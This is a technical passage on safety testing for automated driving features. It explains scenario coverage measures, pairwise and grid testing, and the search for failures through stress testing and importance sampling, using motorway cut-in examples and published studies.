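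The accuracy of such reconstructions varies between parts of the scenario. Chat2Scenic, for example, reproduced roads far more reliably than the movements of other vehicles, which matter most in a cut-in. The report may also omit details that the simulation needs. If an officer wrote that a car "cut in sharply", gaps of 5 m and 20 m both fit the text, and the model has to choose. A reconstruction from text is therefore better treated as a logical scenario, with a range for every value that the report leaves open. Where a crashed car's event recorder has stored its speed and braking, the team can measure the simulation's error against that data.

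### Whether the team has recorded enough

More recordings always help a little, so a team needs a way to tell when the gain has become small. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) uses the expected error of the fitted distribution for this. That error is the squared difference between the estimated and true curves, summed over all values and averaged over all the data sets the team might have collected.

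For kernel density estimation, the smallest achievable error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5) with one parameter and n^(−1/2) with four, where n is the number of recorded events. To halve the error, a team needs about 2.4 times as many cut-ins if it models only the gap, but four times as many if it models all four cut-in parameters jointly to preserve the dependence between them. This error measure suits ordinary cut-ins better than extreme ones, because gaps under 8 m are so rare that even a large relative mistake there adds almost nothing to the total.

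De Gelder and colleagues (2024) examined, among other things, whether the recordings contain every kind of scenario under every relevant condition. Their 18 descriptive tags and ten kinds of scenario gave 180 combinations, and the least common had 12 examples. The tags are coarse, though. In 1,348 of the cut-ins, some nearby vehicle was much slower than the test car, but the tag does not identify which one, so it does not show how often the slow vehicle was the one that cut in.

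The scenarios should also account for everything in the recordings. At first, they covered about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%, but de Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as vague as "driving on a motorway" can also produce a perfect score. A stricter check is to count how many of the surrounding vehicles play a main part in some scenario. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane did, but the share fell for a larger area, partly because no category covered the car two places ahead in a traffic jam. That car matters to a motorway feature because it may be the first to brake.

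Data with high coverage can still be incomplete, meaning that pieces are missing, such as the path of a vehicle that the sensors lost. De Gelder and colleagues leave the measurement of completeness to later research.

None of these measures estimates what the team has never seen. To estimate that, Roßberg and colleagues use the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random coupons someone must draw to own every kind. They add an imaginary category of a chosen rarity to a catalogue and simulate how many recordings they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including the new one. If the new category makes up 1 in 1,000 scenes, they would need 3,853 recordings for the catalogue with 64 categories and 29,986 for the one with 128.

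The jump comes from categories already in the larger catalogue that are rarer than the imaginary one. If a category appeared only once in the 9,841 training scenes, it would take about 29,500 recordings to be 95% certain of seeing it again. The study had 14,058 scenes in total, so the larger catalogue does not pass its own test. The frequencies also differ from those on the road, because the engineers balanced the data so that keeping the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common.

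The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next event will be of a type a team has never recorded. The team sorts its recorded events into types, counts the types seen exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of events. If 12 types appear exactly once among 10,000 recorded cut-ins, the probability that the next cut-in will be of a new type is about 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%.

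Of the 10,000 cut-ins in the collection, 12 are each the only one of their type. If one cut-in is removed at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other 9,999 is therefore 12 in 10,000.

At the highD rate of one cut-in per 13 km, 0.12% means roughly one cut-in of an unseen type every 11,000 km. A hypothetical fleet driving 100 million km a year would meet about 9,000 of them. Most would probably be harmless, but the estimate can't show which could be fatal because it measures only how often new types occur.

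It also rests on assumptions that real recordings strain:

- **Independent events.** If one set of roadworks caused 30 similar odd cut-ins on the same afternoon, that type looks common and the count of single sightings is too low.
- **Unchanged traffic.** The estimate applies to the roads, seasons and vehicles in the recordings. Data from dry summer days say nothing about snow.
- **Fixed types.** If the team counts every cut-in as one type, nothing is ever seen once and the unseen share is zero. If it splits them very finely, almost every cut-in is new. A clustering method that forces each scene into an existing category can't report anything as new either.

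Because the count is small, twelve types could easily have been 7 or 18 by chance, which would change the estimate to 0.07% or 0.18%. A type that occurs once in ten million cut-ins will almost certainly be absent from 10,000 of them, and the estimate includes it in the total but doesn't identify it. A team can reasonably use Good–Turing to compare two recording campaigns, or to decide that another month on the same roads would add little, but it is weak evidence that no deadly situation remains.

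### From an incident to a regression test

Some unseen scenario types will therefore appear only after release. The SOTIF standard calls for a company to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field before it starts selling them. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021), written with Singapore's road approvals in mind, describes a framework that feeds monitoring results back into a scenario database. Turning one event into a permanent test takes more steps than adding a file to a database, as an invented incident illustrates.

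The motorway feature is passing a lorry on a left-hand bend. The lorry swings close to the lane marking without touching it. The feature misclassifies this as a cut-in and brakes at 6 m/s², and the car behind bumps into it. The team replays the recording in simulation with the same software version. If the simulated feature didn't brake, the team would first have to find and fix what the simulator was missing. It does brake, and the engineers find that the software predicted the lorry's path as if the road were straight.

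The team then searches the fleet's recordings for other vehicles that came close to the marking on a bend. This shows how often the situation occurs and gives ranges for the bend's radius, the lorry's distance from the marking and both speeds, which turn the incident into a logical scenario. If the team's vocabulary has no term for a lorry that swings wide, the team has to add one. DGITM recommends this so that later combinations can include the new element.

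Requirements N1 and E1 apply when a car crosses the marking, so neither covers a vehicle that stays in its lane, although the STPA analysis had listed braking for such a vehicle as a danger. The team adds a requirement: *if no vehicle touches the marking and the lane ahead is clear, the feature does not brake harder than 2 m/s².* The old software must fail the test for this requirement, because a test that the faulty version passes can't detect the fault. The corrected software must pass it and also repeat the E1 tests, since software that waits longer to confirm a cut-in may now brake too late for a real one.

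From then on, the test runs with every release. If it used only the recorded incident, engineers could fix the system's behavior in that one bend and not in others. The team therefore hides some variations with other radii and speeds from the developers and uses them only for checking.

Regulators do something similar when companies don't. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described the US government's work on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The warning about emergency vehicles already suggests a test for the motorway feature: traffic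 slows to a standstill, an ambulance approaches from behind, and the feature has to help make room for it.

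## Measuring how much the tests cover

Specifications, recordings and incidents give the motorway team far more possible tests than it can run. The team needs a number for how much of this material its tests have exercised, partly because R185 makes it set targets for covering the ODD. The usual coverage measures have the same form:

coverage = items tested / items in a defined set

The hard part is choosing the set. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options for SUNRISE, a European project that developed a common process for assessing automated vehicles. Following earlier work by Alexander and colleagues, they say a useful measure should give a percentage, and a team should realistically be able to reach 100%. Kilometres driven cannot give a percentage because they have no upper limit, and the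 number of faults found cannot because nobody knows how many there are in total.

### What a team can count

Five measures suit a test programme like this one. The counts in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Motorway feature |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements with at least one valid test / all requirements | N1, E1 and B1 have one test each: 100% |
| ODD attributes | Attribute values present in tests / all values in the ODD | Tests in clear weather and rain, none in fog or snow: 50% of weather values |
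| Scenario categories | Categories with at least one test / all categories possible in the ODD | 30 of the 40 Japanese traffic scenarios away from intersections: 75% |
| Parameter space | Grid cells with at least one test / all permitted cells | 500 of the 2,944 cut-in combinations: 17% |
| Behaviours | Behaviours the feature showed / behaviours it should be capable of | Gentle and hard braking, but no lane change or takeover request: 50% |

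Three tests are enough for full requirements coverage here, although E1 applies to thousands of cut-ins and has only one test, with a gap of 25 m. The measure also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote, such as the missing one for wet roads. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, says the biggest assumption behind requirements coverage is that the requirements are complete. The company also defines the measure differently, as the number of requirements that the system *meets*. If a supplier reports 95%, the buyer should ask whether the other 5% failed their tests or were never tested.

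Attribute coverage does not measure whether conditions were tested in combination. Suppose darkness weakens the camera and a metal barrier confuses the radar. If a team tests each condition separately, the feature always has one good sensor, so the team never tests it with both impaired. *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) similarly objects that scenario coverage may not exercise all the dependencies between a system's components and the conditions around it.

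Scenario categories differ greatly in breadth, and a single harmless cut-in at 80 m is enough to mark the whole cut-in category as tested. Behaviour coverage shows that the feature can brake hard, but not whether it did so at the right moment.

### Twelve tests for 216 conditions

The team can deal with combinations of conditions directly. Suppose it wants to test cut-ins and picks five attributes to vary: road shape (straight, left bend, right bend), light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog, light snow), traffic (sparse, medium, dense) and number of lanes (two, three). These make 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations.

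*Pairwise* testing requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. The five attributes form 89 such pairs of values, and 12 tests can contain them all:

| Test | Weather | Road | Light | Traffic | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Straight | Day | Sparse | 2 |
| 2 | Clear | Left bend | Dusk | Medium | 3 |
| 3 | Clear | Right bend | Night | Dense | 2 |
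| 4 | Rain | Straight | Dusk | Dense | 3 |
| 5 | Rain | Left bend | Night | Sparse | 2 |
| 6 | Rain | Right bend | Day | Medium | 3 |
| 7 | Fog | Straight | Night | Medium | 2 |
| 8 | Fog | Left bend | Day | Dense | 3 |
| 9 | Fog | Right bend | Dusk | Sparse | 2 |
| 10 | Snow | Straight | Day | Medium | 3 |
| 11 | Snow | Left bend | Dusk | Dense | 2 |
| 12 | Snow | Right bend | Night | Sparse | 3 |

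Readers can check the table by picking any two values from different columns and looking for a row with both. For example, fog and three lanes occur together in test 8.

Covering all 89 pairs takes at least 12 tests, because the four weather values and three road shapes form 12 pairs, and each test can include only one of them. Choosing the tests carefully also matters, because 12 picked at random would cover only about 66 of the 89 pairs on average.

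The 12 tests contain only 119 of the 261 possible combinations of three values, or 46%. The only test with rain on a left bend takes place at night in sparse traffic, so no test has a car cutting in on a wet left bend in dense traffic. That situation could plausibly cause problems, because the tyres have less grip and another car is probably close behind.

| Every combination of | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
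|---|---|---|
| One value | 15 | 4 |
| Two values | 89 | 12 |
| Three values | 261 | 36 |
| Four values | 378 | 108 |
| All five values | 216 | 216 |

Some combinations can't occur, such as a low sun shining into the camera through dense fog, and the team has to remove these from the set. Each removal can raise the reported percentage, so an assessor will want to see the reason for each one.

### Gaps and speeds on a grid

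Gaps and speeds are continuous, so the team has to divide each range into steps, as in the invented cut-in grid.

Counting each parameter separately would overstate coverage. Sixteen runs can include every gap, own speed, closing speed and lateral speed at least once, so each parameter would reach 100%, but those runs would fill only about 0.5% of the grid. De Gelder and colleagues describe a published measure of ODD coverage that has this weakness because it treats each continuous parameter by itself. Covering every pair of values from any two parameters would take at least 128 runs, since there are eight own speeds and 16 gaps.

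The number of cells is the product of the number of steps in each parameter, minus the impossible combinations, so every added parameter multiplies it:

| Parameters | Cells |
|---|---|
| The four cut-in parameters | 2,944 |
| Plus four levels of road grip | 11,776 |
| Plus five bend radii | 58,880 |
| Plus six rates at which the other car brakes after cutting in | 353,280 |

At 30 seconds of computing per run, the last grid would take one computer about four months. Halving the size of every step in the original grid would also add computing time, because it multiplies the number of cells by well over ten.

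Tests can miss failures within a cell even when every cell in the grid has been tested. For example, one cell might cover gaps from 20 to 25 m and closing speeds from 50 to 60 km/h. If the feature reacts after half a second, the mildest corner (25 m, 50 km/h) needs braking at 5.3 m/s², which E1 requires. The hardest corner (20 m, 60 km/h) needs about 11.9 m/s², more than E1 requires. The cell therefore includes both collisions the feature must avoid and collisions it may fail to avoid, but a single run at the mildest corner marks the whole cell as tested.

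Glasmacher and colleagues, whose method is in the SUNRISE review, place an ellipsoid around each recorded scenario in the parameter space instead of using fixed cells, and measure the space that the ellipsoids fill together. They divide this by the space that unlimited recording would fill, which they estimate by fitting a curve to the growth so far. The percentage approaches 100% without reaching it. A weakness is that the curve could flatten just because all the recordings come from the same dry motorway.

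Another measure in the review, by Hartjen and colleagues, counts the different sequences of manoeuvres in the recordings and checks whether the count levels off. Nobody knows the final count, so a team can't set a target such as 90% of it.

### Traffic that does not fit a grid

A grid needs the same parameters in every scenario, but a car may have one neighbour at one moment and seven at the next. Mühlenstädt and Bause observe that coverage arguments usually consider factors one at a time or combine at most two or three. They instead represent each moment of traffic as a graph, a set of points with links between them.

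Their software first links the lanes on the map according to whether one lane continues another, runs beside it or goes the opposite way. It then adds a point for each road user and links those that follow each other, travel in neighbouring lanes or approach each other. By default, it links a vehicle to one ahead in its lane only if they are within 100 m of each other. It also leaves out links that are implied by others, such as the link between the first and last of three cars driving in a row.

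Engineers draw small graphs of typical situations, such as two cars in one lane and a third in the next. The software looks for these patterns in the larger graphs and calculates the percentage of points that they account for. A low figure suggests that the catalogue doesn't describe much of the traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar graphs close together, so that unusual scenes stand apart. They applied both methods to Argoverse 2.0, a set of real recordings, and to simulated traffic from CARLA. The network grouped the scenes well enough to help sort them and find unusual ones.

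That is evidence that the method can organise traffic, not that it finds faults. The pattern search compares only the structure of the graphs, so it doesn't distinguish a car 5 m ahead from one 80 m ahead unless the team adds a condition on distance. A cut-in also unfolds over time, as the other car goes from "neighbouring" to "ahead". Mühlenstädt and Bause explain how to build graphs that span several moments, but they concentrate on graphs of single moments.

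Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, start from a fixed list instead. They are engineers at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, and they use 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. Covering the list means having recordings of every type, and someone has to recognise the types in the recordings. The engineers divided this work into three steps:

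1. People watch clips of about ten seconds from a forward-facing camera and mark which conflicts occur.
2. A large vision-language model, which handles both images and text, learns from these labels and then labels many more clips.
3. A small model, SCOUT, learns to predict the large model's labels from sensor data that the car's own software has already processed.

SCOUT remained highly accurate with much less computation than running the large model on every clip. But it also learns the large model's mistakes. If the large model tends to overlook cars that cut in at dusk, SCOUT will too, and the team will believe its recordings lack such events.

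The list also needs adapting to the ODD. In 24 of the conflict types, vehicles turn across or into traffic or meet on crossing paths. Without this change, a motorway feature would score badly because its tests left out situations that its ODD excludes.

### What the vehicle did, and what its software did

R185 also allows manufacturers to measure coverage on the vehicle's behaviour. ASAM's *7.5 Coverage*, part of the OpenSCENARIO standard, lets a team write goals for the scenarios and the variety within them. In one example, a car cuts in and slows down, and the team might require this from the left and the right, with every kind of vehicle. Another example requires at least 50 occurrences of each combination.

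Repeating a scenario matters when the system doesn't behave the same way each time. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, one run has a 5% chance of revealing it, and 50 independent runs have a 92% chance. A measure that marks a cell as tested after one run doesn't account for this difference.

Other measures are based on the software's internal workings. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons in the system's neural networks that at least one test has activated. *Parameter coverage* applies to the planning software's settings. A scenario covers a setting if changing that setting by a certain amount changes the simulation's result. For example, the planner might weigh passenger comfort against distance to the car ahead. If doubling the weight on comfort leaves a simulated cut-in unchanged, that run provides no evidence about whether the weight is right. Parameter coverage assumes a planner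 with explicit rules and costs, so it doesn't suit an end-to-end system.

### Planned tests and tests that took place

A planned test may not produce the situation it was meant to cover. The simulated cut-in described earlier starts when the gap has shrunk to 32 m. If the feature detects slower traffic and reduces its speed to 90 km/h before then, the gap stops shrinking and the other car never changes lanes. The run ends after 15 seconds without a collision. A tool that counts test files would still record a cut-in at 25 m, and perhaps a pass.

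The team therefore needs two figures:

planned coverage = cells with a test in the plan / all permitted cells

executed coverage = cells with at least k valid runs / all permitted cells

Here k is the number of repetitions the team requires. To find the right cell for a run, the software has to measure the speeds and the gap in the recording at the moment the other car touches the marking. Suppose the team plans one run in each of 1,000 cells, which is 34% of the grid. In 80 runs the other car never moves over, and another 60 runs fall in cells that other runs have already filled. Executed coverage is then 860 cells, or 29% of the grid.

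The missing cells are often the ones the team most needs. On a test track, a driver told to cut in at 10 m may leave a little more room for safety, so the cells with the shortest gaps stay empty while the neighbouring ones are tested twice. Executed coverage is also measured on one version of the software, so after an update the team has to repeat the runs or argue that the old results still apply.

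### Four measures together

On 30 April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how assessors should judge coverage under R185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Assessors could evaluate four things, along with how they depend on each other:

- the operating environment
- behavioural competency, meaning what the vehicle can do
- the type or category of scenario
- compliance with the rules of the road

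A footnote acknowledges that no single item can robustly document coverage.

The dependence between them is the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose a team has two entries on each list: dry and wet roads; emergency braking and lane keeping; cut-ins and free driving; the safe-distance rule and the speed limit. It runs one cut-in on a dry road, where the feature brakes hard and restores a safe distance. It then runs one lane-keeping test on a wet road with no traffic, where the feature obeys the speed limit. Coverage of each list is now 100%, yet the feature has never braked hard on a wet road. An assessor who checked combinations of entries across the lists would notice the gap.

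The summary gives no percentage for any of the four, so the company still has to propose its own targets. The wording may also have changed since April. The latest draft GlobalAutoRegs lists is from 13 November 2026.

### What the list leaves out

A team can test everything on its list and learn nothing about what the list is missing. For example, the 12 tests cover 100% of pairs, but none of the 216 combinations above includes low sun, which the hazard analysis had already identified as a danger. If the team adds low sun as a fourth kind of light, there are 101 pairs before it removes any impossible ones, and the same 12 tests cover 88% of them.

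A fall like this is a good sign because it means the team has learned something. The EU guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues recommends a process that produces such falls, in which the team compares its scenario descriptions with accident and driving data, adds missing terms, widens ranges that prove too narrow and combines everything again. The guidance aims at "sufficient coverage" throughout, but it doesn't define how much is sufficient or offer a method for turning the combinations into a catalogue of concrete tests.

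When coverage becomes a target, a company also has a reason to keep its list short. If each parameter has a single band, one cut-in gives 100% coverage. Removing light snow from the five attributes reduces the combinations from 216 to 162 and the minimum number of pairwise tests from 12 to 10. The removal is legitimate if the feature does not operate in snow, but misleading otherwise. An assessor should therefore examine how the company chose the set before looking at the percentage.

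The team can check the list against recordings that weren't used to write it. If 9,700 of 10,000 new cut-ins fit the list's categories and ranges, the other 300 show where it is too narrow. This check can't reveal events that are also missing from the new recordings, and the same limit applies to any judgement about whether field data are complete.

Because of this objection, 100% coverage can't be treated as proof of safety. Coverage is still useful, though, because a low figure is much stronger evidence that testing is inadequate than a high figure is that it's adequate. If the feature's ODD includes fog and the feature has never been tested in fog, the testing is inadequate, whatever the list omits.

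### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Increasing coverage is worth the effort only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and there is little direct evidence that they do for automated vehicles. STADA, the method that builds tests from traffic rules, created far more of the required situations than random placement did, but the number of faults found may not increase in proportion.

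In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) addresses the question more directly. He simulated an automated car on a straight 99 m road with one to five pedestrians. Some pedestrians moved at random, some crossed when the car came near, and others learned by trial and error or planned their path ahead. Each set-up ran for 500 tests. A test counted as interesting, and stopped, when a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

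When there were few pedestrians, the more capable pedestrians produced more interesting tests but covered fewer situations. A team that ranked test sets by situation coverage alone would have preferred the random pedestrians. Part of the result comes from the study's design, because a test that stops early has less time to produce new situations. Franco-Vivo left out whether the car passed because he was studying the pedestrians. We therefore can't tell from the study which set would have found more faults.

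Evidence on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure goes back further for ordinary software. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failure reports from a web browser, a web server, medical devices and a NASA database. No failure needed more than six factors, and one or two were enough to trigger roughly 70% to 97% of failures, depending on the system. This high share is the main argument for pairwise testing.

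Pairwise testing transfers to driving only in part. A web server that fails on a certain pair of settings will often fail whenever that pair occurs, but a driving feature that has trouble with rain at dusk may fail only if the gap is also short and the other car is dark. If a pairwise suite has only one test with rain at dusk, that test would probably miss the problem.

For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test sets for five large programs and checked how many planted faults each set detected. Larger sets generally covered more code and found more faults. Among sets of the same size, coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of faults found, so some of the apparent benefit of coverage came from running more tests.

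Neuron coverage has performed worse as a measure of testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. A high neuron coverage figure for a perception network therefore gives an assessor little reason for confidence.

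A development team can run its own experiment using old software versions with known faults, such as the one that braked for a lorry on a bend. It can build many test sets of the same size, some with high pairwise coverage and some random, and count how many of the old faults each set catches. If the high-coverage sets catch no more than the random ones, the team has probably chosen the wrong attributes. The experiment may favour the methods that originally found the faults, so it should include faults found on the road as well as those found in the simulator.

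## Choosing which concrete tests to run

Coverage figures show which cut-ins the team has not tested, but not which of them to test first. One computer could run the original grid of 2,944 cut-ins in about a day, so the team could test them all. The grid with road grip, bends and later braking added would take about four months, and the team would have to start again after every software update. It then has to choose which tests to run, and the right choice depends on what it wants to learn.

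### Ranking by exposure, criticality and complexity

ISO 34505 includes a step for setting priorities among scenarios. Its final draft, which ISO prepared in early 2025, defines three measures that a team can rank by:

| Measure | What it reflects | A cut-in that scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How probable the scenario is in real driving | 80 m ahead, at the same speed |
| Criticality | The number and weight of the risk factors | 10 m ahead, 60 km/h slower |
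| Complexity | Factors that increase the number of possible parameter combinations | On a four-lane road in rain, among dense traffic that keeps changing lanes |

The draft suggests that criticality can be a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. Taken literally, this gives odd results. Consider two invented cut-ins, and assume that neither car brakes:

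| | Cut-in A | Cut-in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 m | 70 m |
| Closing speed | 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) | 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) |
| Time to collision | 1.8 s | 8.4 s |
| Speed in m/s plus time | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| Speed in m/s minus time | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Speed in km/h minus time | 18.2 | 21.6 |
| Both terms scaled from 0 to 1, time reversed | 0.58 | 0.33 |

A is more urgent, but the plain sum ranks B higher because a longer time to collision raises the score. Subtracting the time puts A first if speed is in metres per second, but B first if it is in km/h, because the speed figures are then 3.6 times larger. A ranking shouldn't depend on the choice of unit, so the last row averages two scaled terms. The first is the closing speed divided by 60 km/h (the top of its range), and the second is 1 − t/10, where t is the time to collision and ten seconds or more counts as harmless.

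Equal weighting is still a choice, but A stays ahead unless speed gets more than about 80% of the weight. In their review of scenario metrics, de Gelder and colleagues warn that combined measures need careful weighting and that no general measure of criticality suits every scenario.

One way to avoid weights is to calculate how hard the feature must brake to prevent contact. After a half-second delay, A needs 2.1 m/s² and B needs 0.5 m/s². Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, graded cut-ins this way. They compared the braking each cut-in needed with human drivers' braking in recorded cut-ins, excluded the trivial and infeasible cases, and sampled the hardest remaining cases most densely. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, completed all 36 resulting tests without a collision but overreacted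 in 81% of cases.

Exposure helps a team decide which extreme values to leave out. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One method in the review by de Gelder and colleagues counts a cut-in as foreseeable if its parameters fall within a range covering 99% of the distribution. This method assumes the parameters are independent, but a later version does not.

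Scenario complexity has no agreed formula. One measure, designed for human drivers, adds the number of actions a driver must take to the number of ways to perform the task, then multiplies the sum by the number of outside stimuli. If a driver must take one action, can either brake or change lanes, and has four things to watch, the score is (1 + 2) × 4 = 12. Complex scenarios take more effort to build, as the ISO draft notes, so a team that always picks the most complex ones will run fewer tests.

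Sorting by exposure alone would fill the list with harmless cut-ins, and sorting by criticality alone would favour unavoidable collisions, such as the cut-in at 10 m and 60 km/h, which has a scaled score of 0.97. The three measures are all calculated without any information about the feature, so they can't show where it is weak. To find its weaknesses, the team has to use the results of early runs to choose later ones.

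### Finding failures and counting them

The team may want to find faults so that engineers can fix them, or to estimate how often the feature would crash on real roads. The search for individual failures is usually called *falsification*, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes it from estimating a failure probability.

Finding crashes and estimating how often they happen need different methods. A search picks runs that are likely to end in a crash, so 100 crashes in 1,000 runs does not mean that the feature crashes in 10% of real cut-ins. A random sample from real traffic estimates the crash rate, but it may need millions of runs to include a single crash.

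### How a search works

Most searches need a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. A genetic algorithm, a common optimisation method, starts by simulating perhaps 100 random cut-ins. It keeps those in which the cars came closest, mixes their parameters, makes small random changes and simulates the new set. After many rounds, most of the cut-ins lie near the limit of what the feature can handle.

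The score can mislead the search. A lorry that passes steadily half a metre away in the next lane looks like a near miss, and time to collision is undefined when the vehicles aren't on a collision course. *How unsafe was the scenario* argues that existing criticality measures do not meet the requirements of such a search. It proposes measuring how close the vehicle came to a collision in time and space, based on the alternative futures of a reference vehicle on the same path. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that searches guided by substitute criteria are not accurate enough to reproduce failure situations.

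Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, makes many random changes to an input and uses automatic checks to flag failures. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports that an existing tool, DriveFuzz, triggered at least one check in 169 of 1,000 runs. Of these 169 runs, 150 involved a red light and 23 a collision. A manual audit found 13 cases whose labels differed from the tool's records and 19 that the reviewers could not classify with confidence. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on which checks the tool makes, and someone has to review the recordings.

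An adversary can also learn during the search. In *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), the other car learns by trial and error when to change lanes, speed up or brake to make the tested car crash. It earns a large reward only if it began its manoeuvre at a safe distance from the tested car. A genetic algorithm then replays the other car's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds.

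Each method had 4,000 test runs in a simple two-dimensional simulator, with two controllers under test. A genetic algorithm alone found more valid failures than random moves. Adversarial learning did worse than the genetic algorithm when it was rewarded for every crash, but better when it was rewarded only for valid crashes. The two-step method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than adversarial learning rewarded only for valid crashes. Each test involved only two vehicles. Both controllers were small learned programs with little training, so a commercial system would probably be much harder to crash.

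### A search on a commercial lorry

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving lorry's planning software in simulated cut-ins. Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company, supported the study. Each test method disturbed the lorry's estimate of the other car's position, with a typical error along the road of 1.5 m at a distance of 25 m.

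Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose these errors step by step. The agent loses points for improbable errors, and loses more if the run ends without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. Both methods used 1,000 training runs before the evaluation:

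| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

The lorry had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which suggests that its true collision rate under these errors is below about 0.15%. The same random sampling made a simple model driver crash in 40.1% of runs, so a search method that works on such a driver may still fail on commercial software. The 94.6% figure measures how well the agent learned to cause crashes.

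Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but the collisions followed similar patterns and relied on less probable errors. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved errors about as probable as those in random sampling. Stress testing is therefore the better choice for finding one reproducible fault quickly, and the diffusion method for finding different kinds of fault. The error model was an assumed upper limit for the sensors rather than a measurement of real ones, so neither method shows how often such errors happen on the road.

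### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure probability from tests that deliberately include too many dangerous cases. Let p(x) be the probability that real traffic produces cut-in x, and let f(x) be 1 if the feature crashes in it and 0 if not. The crash probability per cut-in is

P = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Now suppose the test draws cut-ins from a different distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

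P = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

Let p(x) be the probability density of cut-in x in real traffic and q(x) its density in the tests, and let f(x) be 1 if the cut-in ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability that a cut-in in real traffic ends in a crash is the average of f(x) times a weight, w(x) = p(x) / q(x), over cut-ins drawn from q. To estimate it, the team can run n tests drawn from q, add up the weights of those that crashed, and divide by n. The method requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a crash is possible in real traffic.

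In an invented example, dangerous cut-ins with short gaps and high closing speeds make up 0.1% of real cut-ins, and the test draws from them half the time. Within the dangerous group and within the rest, the test samples cut-ins in proportion to how often they really occur.

| | Dangerous region | All other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cut-ins | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of test draws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
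| Weight of each draw | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Crashes in 10,000 draws | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 2 crashes in 100,000 cut-ins. As a check, 100 of the roughly 5,000 draws in the dangerous region crashed, which is 2%, and 2% of 0.001 is also 0.00002. Plain sampling would need about five million draws to produce 100 crashes.

With 100 crashes, chance makes the estimate uncertain by about 20% either way. The zero in the right-hand column is a bigger worry, because a single crash there would have added 1.998 / 10,000, or 20 in 100,000, and made the estimate 11 times higher. About 5,000 crash-free draws from the harmless region can rule out only crash rates above roughly 60 in 100,000, which is far higher than the estimate. The low estimate therefore depends on a good argument that ordinary cut-ins are safe. Searching for failures outside the dangerous region is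 a useful check, because any crash found there shows that the team drew the region too narrowly.

The estimate also depends on the share of 0.001, which comes from the distribution fitted to recorded cut-ins. If the true share were 0.002, the crash probability would double. The team can sensibly compare the result with a safety target only after checking both assumptions.

### Importance sampling over a whole trip

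A trip contains many decisions by many drivers, so its weight is a product with one factor for each decision whose probability the simulation changed. If the simulation makes 50 decisions twice as likely as in real traffic, the weight is 1/2⁵⁰, which is practically zero. A few runs with larger weights then determine the result.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, limit this problem by changing only one vehicle's behaviour at critical moments. For each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, they multiply its probability in real traffic by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. They then make the most critical vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely.

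In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Simulated human drivers in the same traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to fit real crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic than it looks. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out the effect of perception errors.

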